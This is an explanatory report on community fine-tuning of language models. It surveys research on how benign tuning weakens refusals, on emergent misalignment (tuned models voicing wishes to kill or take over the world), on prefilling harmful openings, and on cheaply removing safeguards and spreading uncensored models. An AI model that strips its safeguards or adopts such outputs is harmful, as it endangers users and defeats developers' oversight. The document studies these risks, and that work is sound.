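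*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 prompts to 105 models, eight times each, asking for single words and counting exact matches. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When asked simply to pick a word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

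Trees are weak evidence about morals, but some evidence suggests that models' values are similar too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* makes leading models choose between pairs of prominent people, companies or countries, and Parikh notes that the resulting rankings are nearly identical. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests models as they carry out tasks, also finds a shared value profile, with each model departing from it on one or two values.

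In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that expressed different values, and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 models. People's choices varied widely within every country. Nearly all the models' English answers favoured secular reasoning over tradition and self-expression over security, but only 41% of the human scores showed both preferences.

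This sameness limits what a community can teach through preference tuning, because members can choose only between the answers a model has written. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, but a congregation can't express that preference if every candidate reply is secular. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%, and all the tuning methods they tested learned people's preferences better.

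The models could evidently write the traditional answers but rarely did so unprompted. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) finds a similar split with American survey questions. Models that favoured one group by default were given extra training in recognising which answer belonged to which group. They could then take the requested group's side on 66% of political questions and 78% of religious ones, but their default answers still matched the favoured group about 90% of the time. A community that tests a model only by telling it whom to imitate could miss this default.

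Part of the resemblance comes from pretraining. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a Llama model that had only been pretrained and trained an adapter on about 1,000 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When they asked for metaphors about time, the model never mentioned a sandwich, and 48% of its answers compared time to a river. The sandwich metaphor appeared only after they repeated the example five to seven times. Fine-tuning strengthened the model's existing habits far more easily than it added new ones.

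Opinions on familiar subjects seem easier to move. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama and Qwen models through training. Training on real chatbot conversations made one small Llama model much more neutral about immigration, mostly within the first tenth of the training, while a different set of instructions made it more supportive. Later preference tuning changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. A community may therefore easily change which side a model takes in a well-known argument, but may need repetition to teach it ideas that are rare in the pretraining text.

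Community tuning appears to make a model's answers somewhat less like those of other models. Parikh scored each model by how improbable its answers were given the other models' answers, measured in bits, with each additional bit meaning an answer was half as likely. The six models tuned for a persona or by a community averaged 2.50 bits, compared with 1.54 for models from the leading American companies. But this is a small sample of hobbyist favourites such as Hermes and MythoMax. When Parikh made the most divergent models in the census give their most likely answer each time, most of them moved back towards the common answers.

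### Whose votes does a model learn from?

Even a model that predicted a subreddit's upvotes perfectly would reflect only its most active members, because people who read without voting don't affect the scores. Goyal and colleagues mention that scores also depend on how visible a comment was, when it appeared, and people's tendency to vote for what is already popular. To offset the advantage of being posted first, Kumar and colleagues counted a comment as preferred only if it got at least twice as many upvotes as an earlier one. But the preferences of a minority that loses every vote still disappear from the training data.

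Reddit's public data make disagreement hard to measure because they include only a comment's net score. A comment with 10 votes for and 5 against looks the same as one with 100 for and 95 against. Lin and Wei estimated the missing counts from the approval rate of the whole post, but that rate can't distinguish a comment that split the community from one that few people noticed. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats each community as if its members all agreed. They also warn of echo chambers, since a model trained this way may learn a community's prejudices along with its tastes.

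*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) proposes a tuning method for communities that have no votes to learn from, either because they can't pay people to label answers or because their subjects are too sensitive for labeling. The method infers a community's norms from the kinds of replies it already accepts. This lets more groups tune models, but members may tolerate a reply without approving of it.

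The alternative is to ask people directly, as Dal Molin and Rowe did in *Fine-Tuning as Repair?*. They worked with 65 participants to build a dataset about gender bias, tuned Llama 3.1 8B on it, and had 19 other people question the model. They present the work as a proof of concept. This approach gives participants a say in what the model learns, which upvotes never gave Reddit's users, but 65 people can't establish what a large, divided community thinks.

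### Three groups that wrote their own rules

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public participation in AI, tried a more formal method of deciding who speaks for a group. It had already worked with Anthropic on the exercise with the American public, and CIP's *Community Models* describes a version that any group could use with an open model.

Members first propose principles and vote on one another's proposals through Polis, an online polling tool. Software then groups the members into clusters by how they voted, and a principle enters the group's constitution only if it has high support in every cluster. Suppose a community of 100 people splits into clusters of 80 and 20. If 76 people in the larger cluster and 6 in the smaller one support a principle, it has 82% support overall and would win an ordinary vote, but it fails under CIP's rule because most of the smaller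 cluster is against it.

Three of the groups that tried this had very different needs:

- Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a model fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Their constitution emphasised knowledge of local government, data protection in line with Sri Lankan law, and local examples for technical ideas.
- Nigerian digital influencers wanted help with privacy, misinformation and cultural respect. Their model was to flag ethical red lines and to suggest local solutions before outside ones.
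- The Second Life Project, for people returning to society after long prison terms, wanted somewhere safe to ask questions. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents, so standard advice to talk to someone may put these users at risk. Their constitution told the model always to put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer.

The last of these rules is the best argument for the process. CIP says that a panel of outside experts would have been unlikely to think of it, and an upvote count wouldn't have produced it either. Requiring support in every cluster protects a minority from principles it rejects, but it also excludes principles that matter greatly to that minority if another cluster doesn't share the concern.

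CIP gave the models the constitution as a written instruction instead of retraining them, so the results were not community-tuned models. For each question, the model consulted the constitution, drafted an answer, checked the draft against the principles and revised it before the user saw anything. Instructions may still be a safer way to customise a model than retraining.

All three groups finished their constitutions and got working models, but members used the models very little. CIP mainly attributes this to having built personal chatbots, because people can ask a chatbot for the particular kind of help they want. Most people use AI alone, and a model shaped by the community was less useful to them than ChatGPT with a prompt about whatever was on their mind. CIP also had no plan for getting the models into people's daily routines. Members also tended to agree on abstract values such as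 fairness before they had identified anything specific that existing models got wrong.

CIP concludes that collective rules make more sense where individuals can't choose the system for themselves, such as when a school district adopts an AI tutor, a hospital uses AI to help decide which patients to see first, or a court buys software to manage its cases. This is plausible, but CIP bases it on observations and conversations with the groups, not on usage figures or a trial in any such institution. The low use is also weak evidence about how faithful the models were, because CIP reports no test of whether members recognised their own views in the answers.

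## Does fine-tuning on harmless content weaken safety training?

Fine-tuning on harmless content can weaken safety training, even when nobody wants the model to refuse less. The effect ranges from no measurable change to the loss of most refusals, and the training method seems to explain much of that range. So a community that only wants to teach a model its tastes still has reason to care about technical choices, such as whether to train an adapter or every weight.

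### The first experiments with ordinary data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on two ordinary sets of instructions and answers, with one pass through each. Stanford researchers had generated the first, Alpaca, with an OpenAI model. The second, Dolly, has about 15,000 examples from the software company Databricks, of tasks such as summarising a text or answering a question. GPT-4 scored every response to the harmful requests from 1 to 5 for harm. The harmful-compliance rates below count only responses that scored 5.

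| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 1.29 | 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 1.25 | 2.11 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 1.05 | 1.79 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 1.05 | 1.61 |

Each model still gave the worst kind of answer to fewer than a third of the requests, and training on deliberately harmful examples weakens safety training far more, even with much less data. But someone who tunes a model on summaries and trivia has no reason to expect any change in its refusals. Qi and colleagues imagine a school that tunes a chatbot for its pupils, trusts the base model's safety training and doesn't test the result.

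Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others in both models, so a quick check on other subjects could miss the problem. Training with a higher learning rate, which moves the weights further at each step, or with fewer examples per step generally did more damage. More passes through the data didn't always make the models more harmful, possibly because the overtrained models had become bad at answering any request, including harmful ones.

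Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell looked at abusive language instead in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024). They gave 28 models 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke abuse, and used a classifier to count hateful replies. The study included adapters they trained on Dolly for six chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Toxic output rose from 1.1% to 8.8% in Gemma-2B, from 0.6% to 6.0% in Gemma-2-2B, and by about three percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and two of Microsoft's Phi models. Llama-2-7B-chat went from 6.3% to 5.8%, too small a difference to count as a real change.

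Hawkins and colleagues also tested 12 popular variants that other people had made from these six models, and the results were hard to predict. One variant of Llama-3.1-8B was meant to improve its German and another its Chinese. On the prompts most likely to provoke abuse, the original produced toxic replies 7.2% of the time, the German variant 5.7% and the Chinese variant 10.2%. Across all prompts, one variant of Phi-3 produced toxic replies 10.0% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the original, while a Japanese variant of Phi-3.5 was slightly less toxic than its base model. None of the 12 came with published safety results.

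An uncensored variant of Gemma-2-2B produced toxic text 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the original. The rates can be this close because the test measures toxic language rather than compliance with harmful requests. A model that politely explained how to break into a house would do well on it.

### Newer models, with large and small effects

The problem persists in models newer than Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five passes through either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, then ran the 2023 test requests on them. They compared training every weight with training an adapter, and averaged the results of two runs.

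| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| 100 examples, every weight | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 100 examples, adapter | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 examples, every weight | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| 5,000 examples, adapter | 44.8% | 9.1% |

The most dramatic figures come from models that few people would want to use. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%, Llama's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after Guo and colleagues trained every weight on 100 examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000. A community would probably notice that such a model was broken and discard it.

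The Llama adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying. That model still scored 65.3% on the knowledge test, so it would have seemed to work normally, but it complied with nearly half of the harmful requests.

Extra safety training beforehand gave no reliable protection. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on 256 additional refusals, which reduced its harmful-compliance rate to zero. After they fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, the rate rose to 85.7% when they trained every weight and 24.5% when they trained only an adapter, both higher than for the ordinary model.

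Several other recent experiments found little or no effect. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The average harm score on 520 harmful requests, where 1 means a clear refusal, was 1.01 before training and 1.00 afterwards. With 1,000 ordinary examples it was 1.13, and Qwen3-4B scored 1.00 after the same training. These results agree with Guo and colleagues' result for adapters trained on small amounts of data.

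Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained adapters on medical, legal and financial data, which is closer to what a professional community might use. The models had 1.1 to 2.6 billion weights. Compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points in the safety-trained models. The largest average rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B on medical data.

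That medical and legal training consisted mostly of exam questions, short research questions and contract extracts, and each adapter saw between 9,500 and 15,000 examples. The number of examples therefore can't fully explain the much larger effect that Guo and colleagues found with 5,000. Training on Alpaca teaches a model to carry out almost any instruction, while training on medical exam questions mostly teaches it to pick an option. The exam questions may therefore disturb its refusals less, though nobody has tested this directly.

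Paramkusham also found that a punctuation mismatch had made one model's safety training appear to collapse. The scoring software looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals that Llama 3.2 1B wrote with a curly one. This inflated the model's measured harmful-compliance rate several times over. Other results that depend on counting refusal phrases could contain similar mistakes.

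Refusal counts can also miss changes in the answers a model does give. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini still refused many harmful requests after training on Dolly, but some of its remaining answers were hostile, and one threatened to kill the user for voting. The untuned model produced nothing like this.

### Has the model forgotten its safety training?

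The oldest explanation is forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites a skill that the examples never use. Qi and colleagues suggested this in 2023 but didn't test it.

Hawkins and colleagues proposed a test. If tuned models forget their safety training, their toxicity should return to the level of the pretrained model the developer started from. If they are instead learning from the new data, different models trained on the same data should end up about equally toxic.

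They left the test for future work, but their figures allow a rough version. After training on Dolly, Gemma-2-2B was at 6.0%, close to its pretrained version's 6.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B was at 7.3%, close to its pretrained version's 7.8%. Both results fit forgetting well. But Gemma-2B ended above its pretrained version (8.8% against 5.0%), and Llama-2-7B stayed well below its own (5.8% against 9.2%). The six chat models ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before the training and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it. That slightly favours learning from the data, but the pretrained models were in much the same range, so these figures aren't enough to settle the question.

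Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply erase a model's knowledge of what is harmful. After training on 100 harmless examples made a model comply with harmful requests, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring its compliance rate back to zero. A model that had lost that knowledge would presumably have needed more.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. They had already worked out the direction in which harmful training data would push the weights and the direction in which further safety training would push them. The weights moved steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. If tuning simply reversed safety training, they should have moved backwards along the latter.

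The decline was also uneven. The model's safety score, where higher is safer, fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were changing fastest, then dropped below 1 after the changes had slowed. A group that tested its model partway through training could therefore get a reassuring result shortly before most of the decline.

### Safety in the first few words

Safety training may be easy to disturb because so much of it affects only how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models with no safety training. A Llama-2-7B model that had only been pretrained gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining that text beginning with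 a refusal usually continues as one.

Developers can make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its responses. Qi and colleagues compared versions of a model with and without safety training, token by token along a harmful answer, and found that their predictions differed most at the start. The safety-trained version began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers wrote the first few words of a harmful answer for safety-trained models, the rate at which the models continued with harmful content rose from near zero to over 50%.

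This pattern occurs because training examples rarely show a model starting to explain how to commit a burglary and then stopping, so the model gets little training in breaking off a harmful answer.

Fine-tuning can quickly undo a protection that depends on the first few words of a response. In the researchers' experiment, six steps of training on a set of 100 harmful examples raised harmful compliance from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most in the first tokens. The same mechanism should apply to harmless data such as Alpaca, which also teaches a model to start answering straight away, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate that.

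Safety training can be made to reach past the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains models in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, the method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as much, on average, as standard preference tuning did.

### A refusal signal that loses out

Guo and colleagues think a tuned model can still recognise a harmful request but no longer connects that recognition to a refusal. They call this connection "routing". A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which words it favours at each layer. In a tuned Llama model, the preference for words of refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the preference for words of compliance grew earlier and became stronger.

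They also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights, using a matrix called the empirical Fisher:

F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ = ∇ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is a refusal of the harmful request xᵢ, and gᵢ measures how a small change in each weight would affect the log probability of that refusal. The largest eigenvalue of F measures how sensitive refusals are to weight changes in the most sensitive direction. It rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer after training on 100 Alpaca examples. The equivalent figure for answering science questions rose only 1.2-fold, which is consistent with refusals being easier to disrupt than knowledge.

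Two of their other tests are less convincing. They copied the final layer's output from the original model into the tuned one and recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But a model's next word depends directly on that output, so copying it would transfer almost any difference between two models. They also found that starting the tuned model's answers with "I'm sorry" reduced harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy of Llama with the most safety training. They take this as a sign that the model's knowledge of harm survived, but Qi and colleagues got a similar result in 2024 from a model with no safety training.

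The fast recovery after 10 examples fits the routing explanation better, as does some work on audio models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) also finds that tuned models could still detect harmful content after they had stopped refusing it. In the worst case, compliance with harmful requests rose from below 10% to 87.12%. Those experiments used harmless recordings chosen for their similarity to harmful ones, so ordinary recordings might have a much smaller effect.

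Guo and colleagues tested whether a few unusual examples cause most of the damage. They chose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training, judging by how each would change the model's weights. Most of the damage remained when they trained every weight of Llama on these examples, with a harmful-compliance rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

### Learning to answer where the model used to refuse

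Wang and colleagues, in their work on safety offset learning, focus on which of a model's behaviors the training changes. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training a model on helpful answers to such requests teaches it to stop refusing them. This is an improvement, but the model may also become more willing to answer requests that really are harmful.

In a controlled comparison, researchers inserted the same words into harmless requests in two different arrangements. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% of the requests in one arrangement and 94% in the other. The researchers then trained it on each arrangement separately, using the same harmless answers. It complied with 69% of harmful test requests after training on one arrangement and 5% after training on the other.

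They suggest that in the second case the model could learn a narrow rule for handling the inserted words, so it did not need to change how it treated requests in general. In the first case it had no such rule to learn, and it became less inclined to refuse anything. Across all nine conditions, the share of training requests that the model had initially refused hardly predicted the later damage (correlation 0.10). The damage was large only when the model had to overcome many refusals and had no easy way to treat them as exceptions.

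Wang and colleagues ran each condition once and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 64 points. The theory also explains why ordinary Alpaca examples had no effect in their experiments, since the model had rarely refused those requests to begin with. It doesn't easily explain why 100 such examples did so much damage when Guo and colleagues trained every weight. A more general disturbance of the model probably contributed there.

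### When narrow training changes a model broadly

So far the damage has mostly meant fewer refusals. Emergent misalignment is a different failure, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The tuned model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Insecure code isn't exactly harmless, but none of the training examples mentioned killing people or taking over the world.

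Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how often this happens. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning itself. They then gave each version 240 unfinished sentences to complete, including one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code, and about tracking the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

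GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of 12 open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, did so in both runs. Three more did so in one run, and the other seven in neither. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that the original experiment's best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%.

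These results are fairly reassuring for most communities, which tune much smaller models, but other training data seem to cause the problem more reliably. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models tested became misaligned after training on each of three datasets, which covered risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) produced the effect in Gemma3-4B, an image-reading model with only four billion weights, by training it on plainly harmful material: photographs of faces paired with racist stereotypes. On unrelated questions, its misalignment score was 70.71 out of 100 when the questions came with images and 41.19 when they were text alone. A group that tunes an image-reading model but tests it only with text could therefore underestimate the damage.

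Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned on average 93% of the coding task. They conclude that overtraining causes it and that stopping earlier often prevents it. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. The two results are compatible because a model usually learns the task slightly less well when training stops early.

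The effect may also depend on superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after seeing just a few good examples. Much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

Nobody has settled why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. One theory is that it strengthens a villainous persona already present in the model, and another is that the model learns the intentions implied by the data. A third attributes the spread to the training process itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have supported each theory with different models and data, so the theories can't be compared directly.

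### What might happen to a forum's model?

The experiments above suggest that if a home-brewing forum trained an adapter on a few hundred of its best answers, its model would probably refuse about as many harmful requests as before. Using the forum's whole archive would be riskier. A million words of discussion is about 10,000 posts of 100 words each, twice as many examples as Guo and colleagues used when their Llama adapter reached 44.8%. Their Qwen2.5 adapter reached only 9.1%, and most new variants start from Qwen models, but the collapse of Qwen3-8B on Dolly means that the forum couldn't count on a rate that low.

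The subject of the forum may matter as much as its size. A group that helps drug users avoid overdoses, or one for crime novelists, has good reasons to discuss topics that a cautious model refuses. If safety offset learning works as Wang and colleagues think, training on a wide variety of those conversations could weaken refusals well beyond the group's subject. Conversations from a home-brewing forum would carry less of this risk. Emergent misalignment suggests a separate danger for forums full of reckless investment tips or bad medical advice, even if their members are friendly and never discuss hurting anyone. Both predictions are extrapolations from datasets that researchers built or selected for their experiments.

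Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on real social media in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They trained Llama 3 8B on posts from Twitter, now X, and then on 5,000 Alpaca examples. The model's risk score on a set of harmful requests rose from 61.4 out of 100 to 88.8 after training on short, popular posts, but only to 68.0 after the same amount of text from long posts that nobody had liked or shared. This is a concern for communities that choose their training data by upvotes.

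When Xing and colleagues sorted the posts by quality instead, the score rose to 84.4 after junk posts and to 83.8 after good ones, so choosing thoughtful posts wouldn't necessarily help. The Alpaca training may have caused part of each increase. The starting score is surprisingly high for a safety-trained model, so these numbers aren't comparable with the harmful-compliance rates in other studies. The posts also came from all over the site, so the results may not hold for a single forum, which has its own members, subjects and rules.

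Nobody seems to have published a test of a model's refusals before and after training on a single community's own posts. The effect of preference tuning on a forum's votes is also unknown, because nearly all the experiments here trained models to copy written answers. Few studies test the variants that people actually share. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines 14 models from two small families on Hugging Face, but this hand-picked sample deliberately includes some unsafe models, so it can't show how often an ordinary community damages its model by accident.

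## How cheaply are safeguards removed on purpose, and how often?

For many open-weight models, removing refusals on purpose costs a few dollars at most, and downloading a copy that someone else has altered is free. People had published thousands of these uncensored models by early 2026. The number of people who use them and the amount of harm the models do are much less certain.

### The price since 2023

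In a 2023 study, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. They also tested removing safeguards on purpose. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples undid much of its safety training and cost less than $0.20 in OpenAI fees.

Removing safeguards from larger models cost more that year, though still very little. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned several open-weight models to undo their safety training on a budget of under $200. The largest, Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before fine-tuning and five afterwards. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test went from 62% to 63%, so it seemed no less capable. The researchers did not release the altered weights.

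Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, did much the same to GPT-4 through OpenAI's tuning service, at an estimated cost of under $245. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference tuning.) The tuned model helped with 94.9% of 59 harmful requests, up from 6.8%, and its score fell by at most three percentage points on any of five standard tests. About three quarters of the estimated cost is for preparing the examples, mostly wages. The rest is based on an assumed price, because OpenAI didn't yet offer GPT-4 tuning to the public. The tuned model still refused six of 16 harder requests until the researchers pressed it further.

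In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the refusals from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50, and from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50, using one rented chip. These sums cover only the rental, because Volkov reused examples from earlier projects, so comparing $2.50 with the $200 of 2023 exaggerates the fall in cost. Volkov's comparison of computing time is fairer. It shows a drop from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

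In February 2026, Microsoft reported that training on very little data undid the safety training of 15 models, each with 7 to 20 billion weights, and that the models lost little of their usefulness.

Removing safeguards no longer takes a research team. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that Financial Times journalists removed the protections from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The Financial Times also tested altered models with Alice, an AI safety group, and the models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

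These sums are tiny compared with the cost of making the model. Meta reported that pretraining Llama 3 70B took about 6.4 million hours of computing on H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost nearly $13 million, about five million times Volkov's $2.50, not counting salaries, data and failed runs. Volkov points out that Meta also hires hundreds of people to judge answers for its safety training.

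Removing a small model's refusals costs roughly 60 cents, about as much as tuning it once on a club's archive of discussion. Any group that can afford to tune a model to its own tastes can therefore also afford to remove the model's limits.

### What a few dollars doesn't buy

Removing a model's refusals does not give it new knowledge. Zhan and colleagues note that weaker uncensored models may simply lack the information that someone making a chemical weapon would need. The harmful-compliance rate is a poor measure of this because it usually counts attempts to answer, and Volkov warns that a model could score highly while writing gibberish. The GPT-4 result is stronger on this point, since an expert judged whether the answers were useful. Lermen and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 posed only limited misuse risks, and expected later ones to be far more dangerous. Open-weight models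 have improved enormously since then, so the same few dollars now buy a much more capable model without safeguards.

The developer's options also depend on who holds the weights. After Zhan and colleagues reported their results, OpenAI began to filter some harmful prompts, although the training examples still passed its checks. Meta can't filter prompts to a copy of Llama on somebody's own computer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, concludes from this research that removal is possible on closed models but "far cheaper and irreversible" when the weights are public. The evidence for "irreversible" is stronger than the evidence for "far cheaper", since the cheapest removal of 2023, at under $0.20, was on a closed model.

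### One altered model, many copies

Most people who run an uncensored model use one that someone else made. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a September report by the AI security company 10a Labs, traces how these models spread. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 originals, which are models whose makers deliberately altered their safety behaviour. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which are small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card, or an average of 2.4 copies per original.

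The number of copies per model varies widely around the average. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models, or more than nine per model, while everyone else's models averaged fewer than two. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies. One of them takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussion threads. Another belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, very few of them uncensored. The student seems to convert whatever is available, which helps uncensored models spread whether or not they are interested in removing refusals.

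The originals come from a more scattered group. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 makers, 61% of whom had published a single uncensored model, and just 24% of makers also distributed compressed copies. This division of labour makes models harder to take down, because if a maker deletes the original, copies remain under other accounts and on other sites.

Companies also commission and sell uncensored models. Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, commissioned one from a well-known maker, and members of the public then produced 73 copies of it. Venice sells access to one of its uncensored models for $0.20 per million input tokens, so customers don't need a computer that can run it.

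Production sped up sharply in late 2025, after a developer released software that automated the removal of safeguards. Makers published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. 10a Labs treats the software as the main cause of the speedup, and the timing fits, but the software can't account for the whole increase. It was used to make 54% of new originals in early 2026. The other 46% would come to about 155 a month, still well above the old average. Output was probably growing before the release, which a 22-month average doesn't show.

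Even with copies and merged models included, 10a Labs' total of 12,182 uncensored models is less than 1% of the models that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face in 2025. People who make uncensored models don't seem to seek out Chinese models to modify. Since mid-2025, about half of new uncensored releases have been based on models of Chinese origin, while Qwen alone accounts for a larger share of new variants of all kinds. 10a Labs concludes that makers use Qwen because it is widely available.

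### Why an earlier study counted 11,598

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 11,598 uncensored models in August 2025, more than three times 10a Labs' headline figure, even though its data ended eight months earlier. The figures differ because the two studies counted different things, not because the number of uncensored models fell.

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
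|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Up to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| What counts as uncensored | Any model without proper safeguards | A model whose safety behaviour someone deliberately altered |
| Method | Inferred from descriptions and family links | Searched by keyword and maker, then sorted by GPT-5 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647, included in the headline figure | 8,164, counted separately |
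| All other models | 2,951 | 4,018 (3,471 originals and 547 merges) |
| Headline figure | 11,598 | 3,471 |

Most of the gap between the two studies' counts comes from compressed copies. Without them, the earlier study's total is 2,951 models, fewer than the 3,471 originals in 10a Labs' count, as expected, since the earlier study ended before the surge of late 2025.

The remaining models still don't match, because Lin and colleagues used a broader definition. They included models that never had any safety training to remove, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary release from the French company Mistral. They also included models from before 2024. If 10a Labs had added its copies and merges to its headline count, the total would have been 12,182, which is close to 11,598 partly by coincidence.

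Lin and colleagues' count is better checked, but 10a Labs' count comes closer to measuring deliberate removal. Lin and colleagues began with about 1,200 models already labelled uncensored and a matching number labelled safe. Their software then classified 17,104 candidates by their descriptions and the models they descended from, on the principle that a model tuned from an uncensored one is probably uncensored too. They tested 84 of the models it picked out and judged all of them uncensored. 10a Labs relied on a single pass by a language model, which discarded 30% of the search results as irrelevant, and nobody measured how often it was wrong.

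"Uncensored" models still refuse some harmful requests. In tests by Lin and colleagues, they answered 69% of such requests without a refusal, compared with 23% for ordinary models. 10a Labs cites a third count, by Sokhansanj in September 2025, of 8,608 models that complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

### Who uses uncensored models, and what harm do they do?

Download counts are a poor measure of how much people use a model. The models in Lin and colleagues' study averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, but ten models account for nearly half. Mistral-7B-v0.1 leads with about 20 million. Many people who downloaded it presumably wanted a good small model to build on and never thought about refusals. One person can also download a model many times, or download it once and run it for years on a private computer that sends no record of the conversations to anyone.

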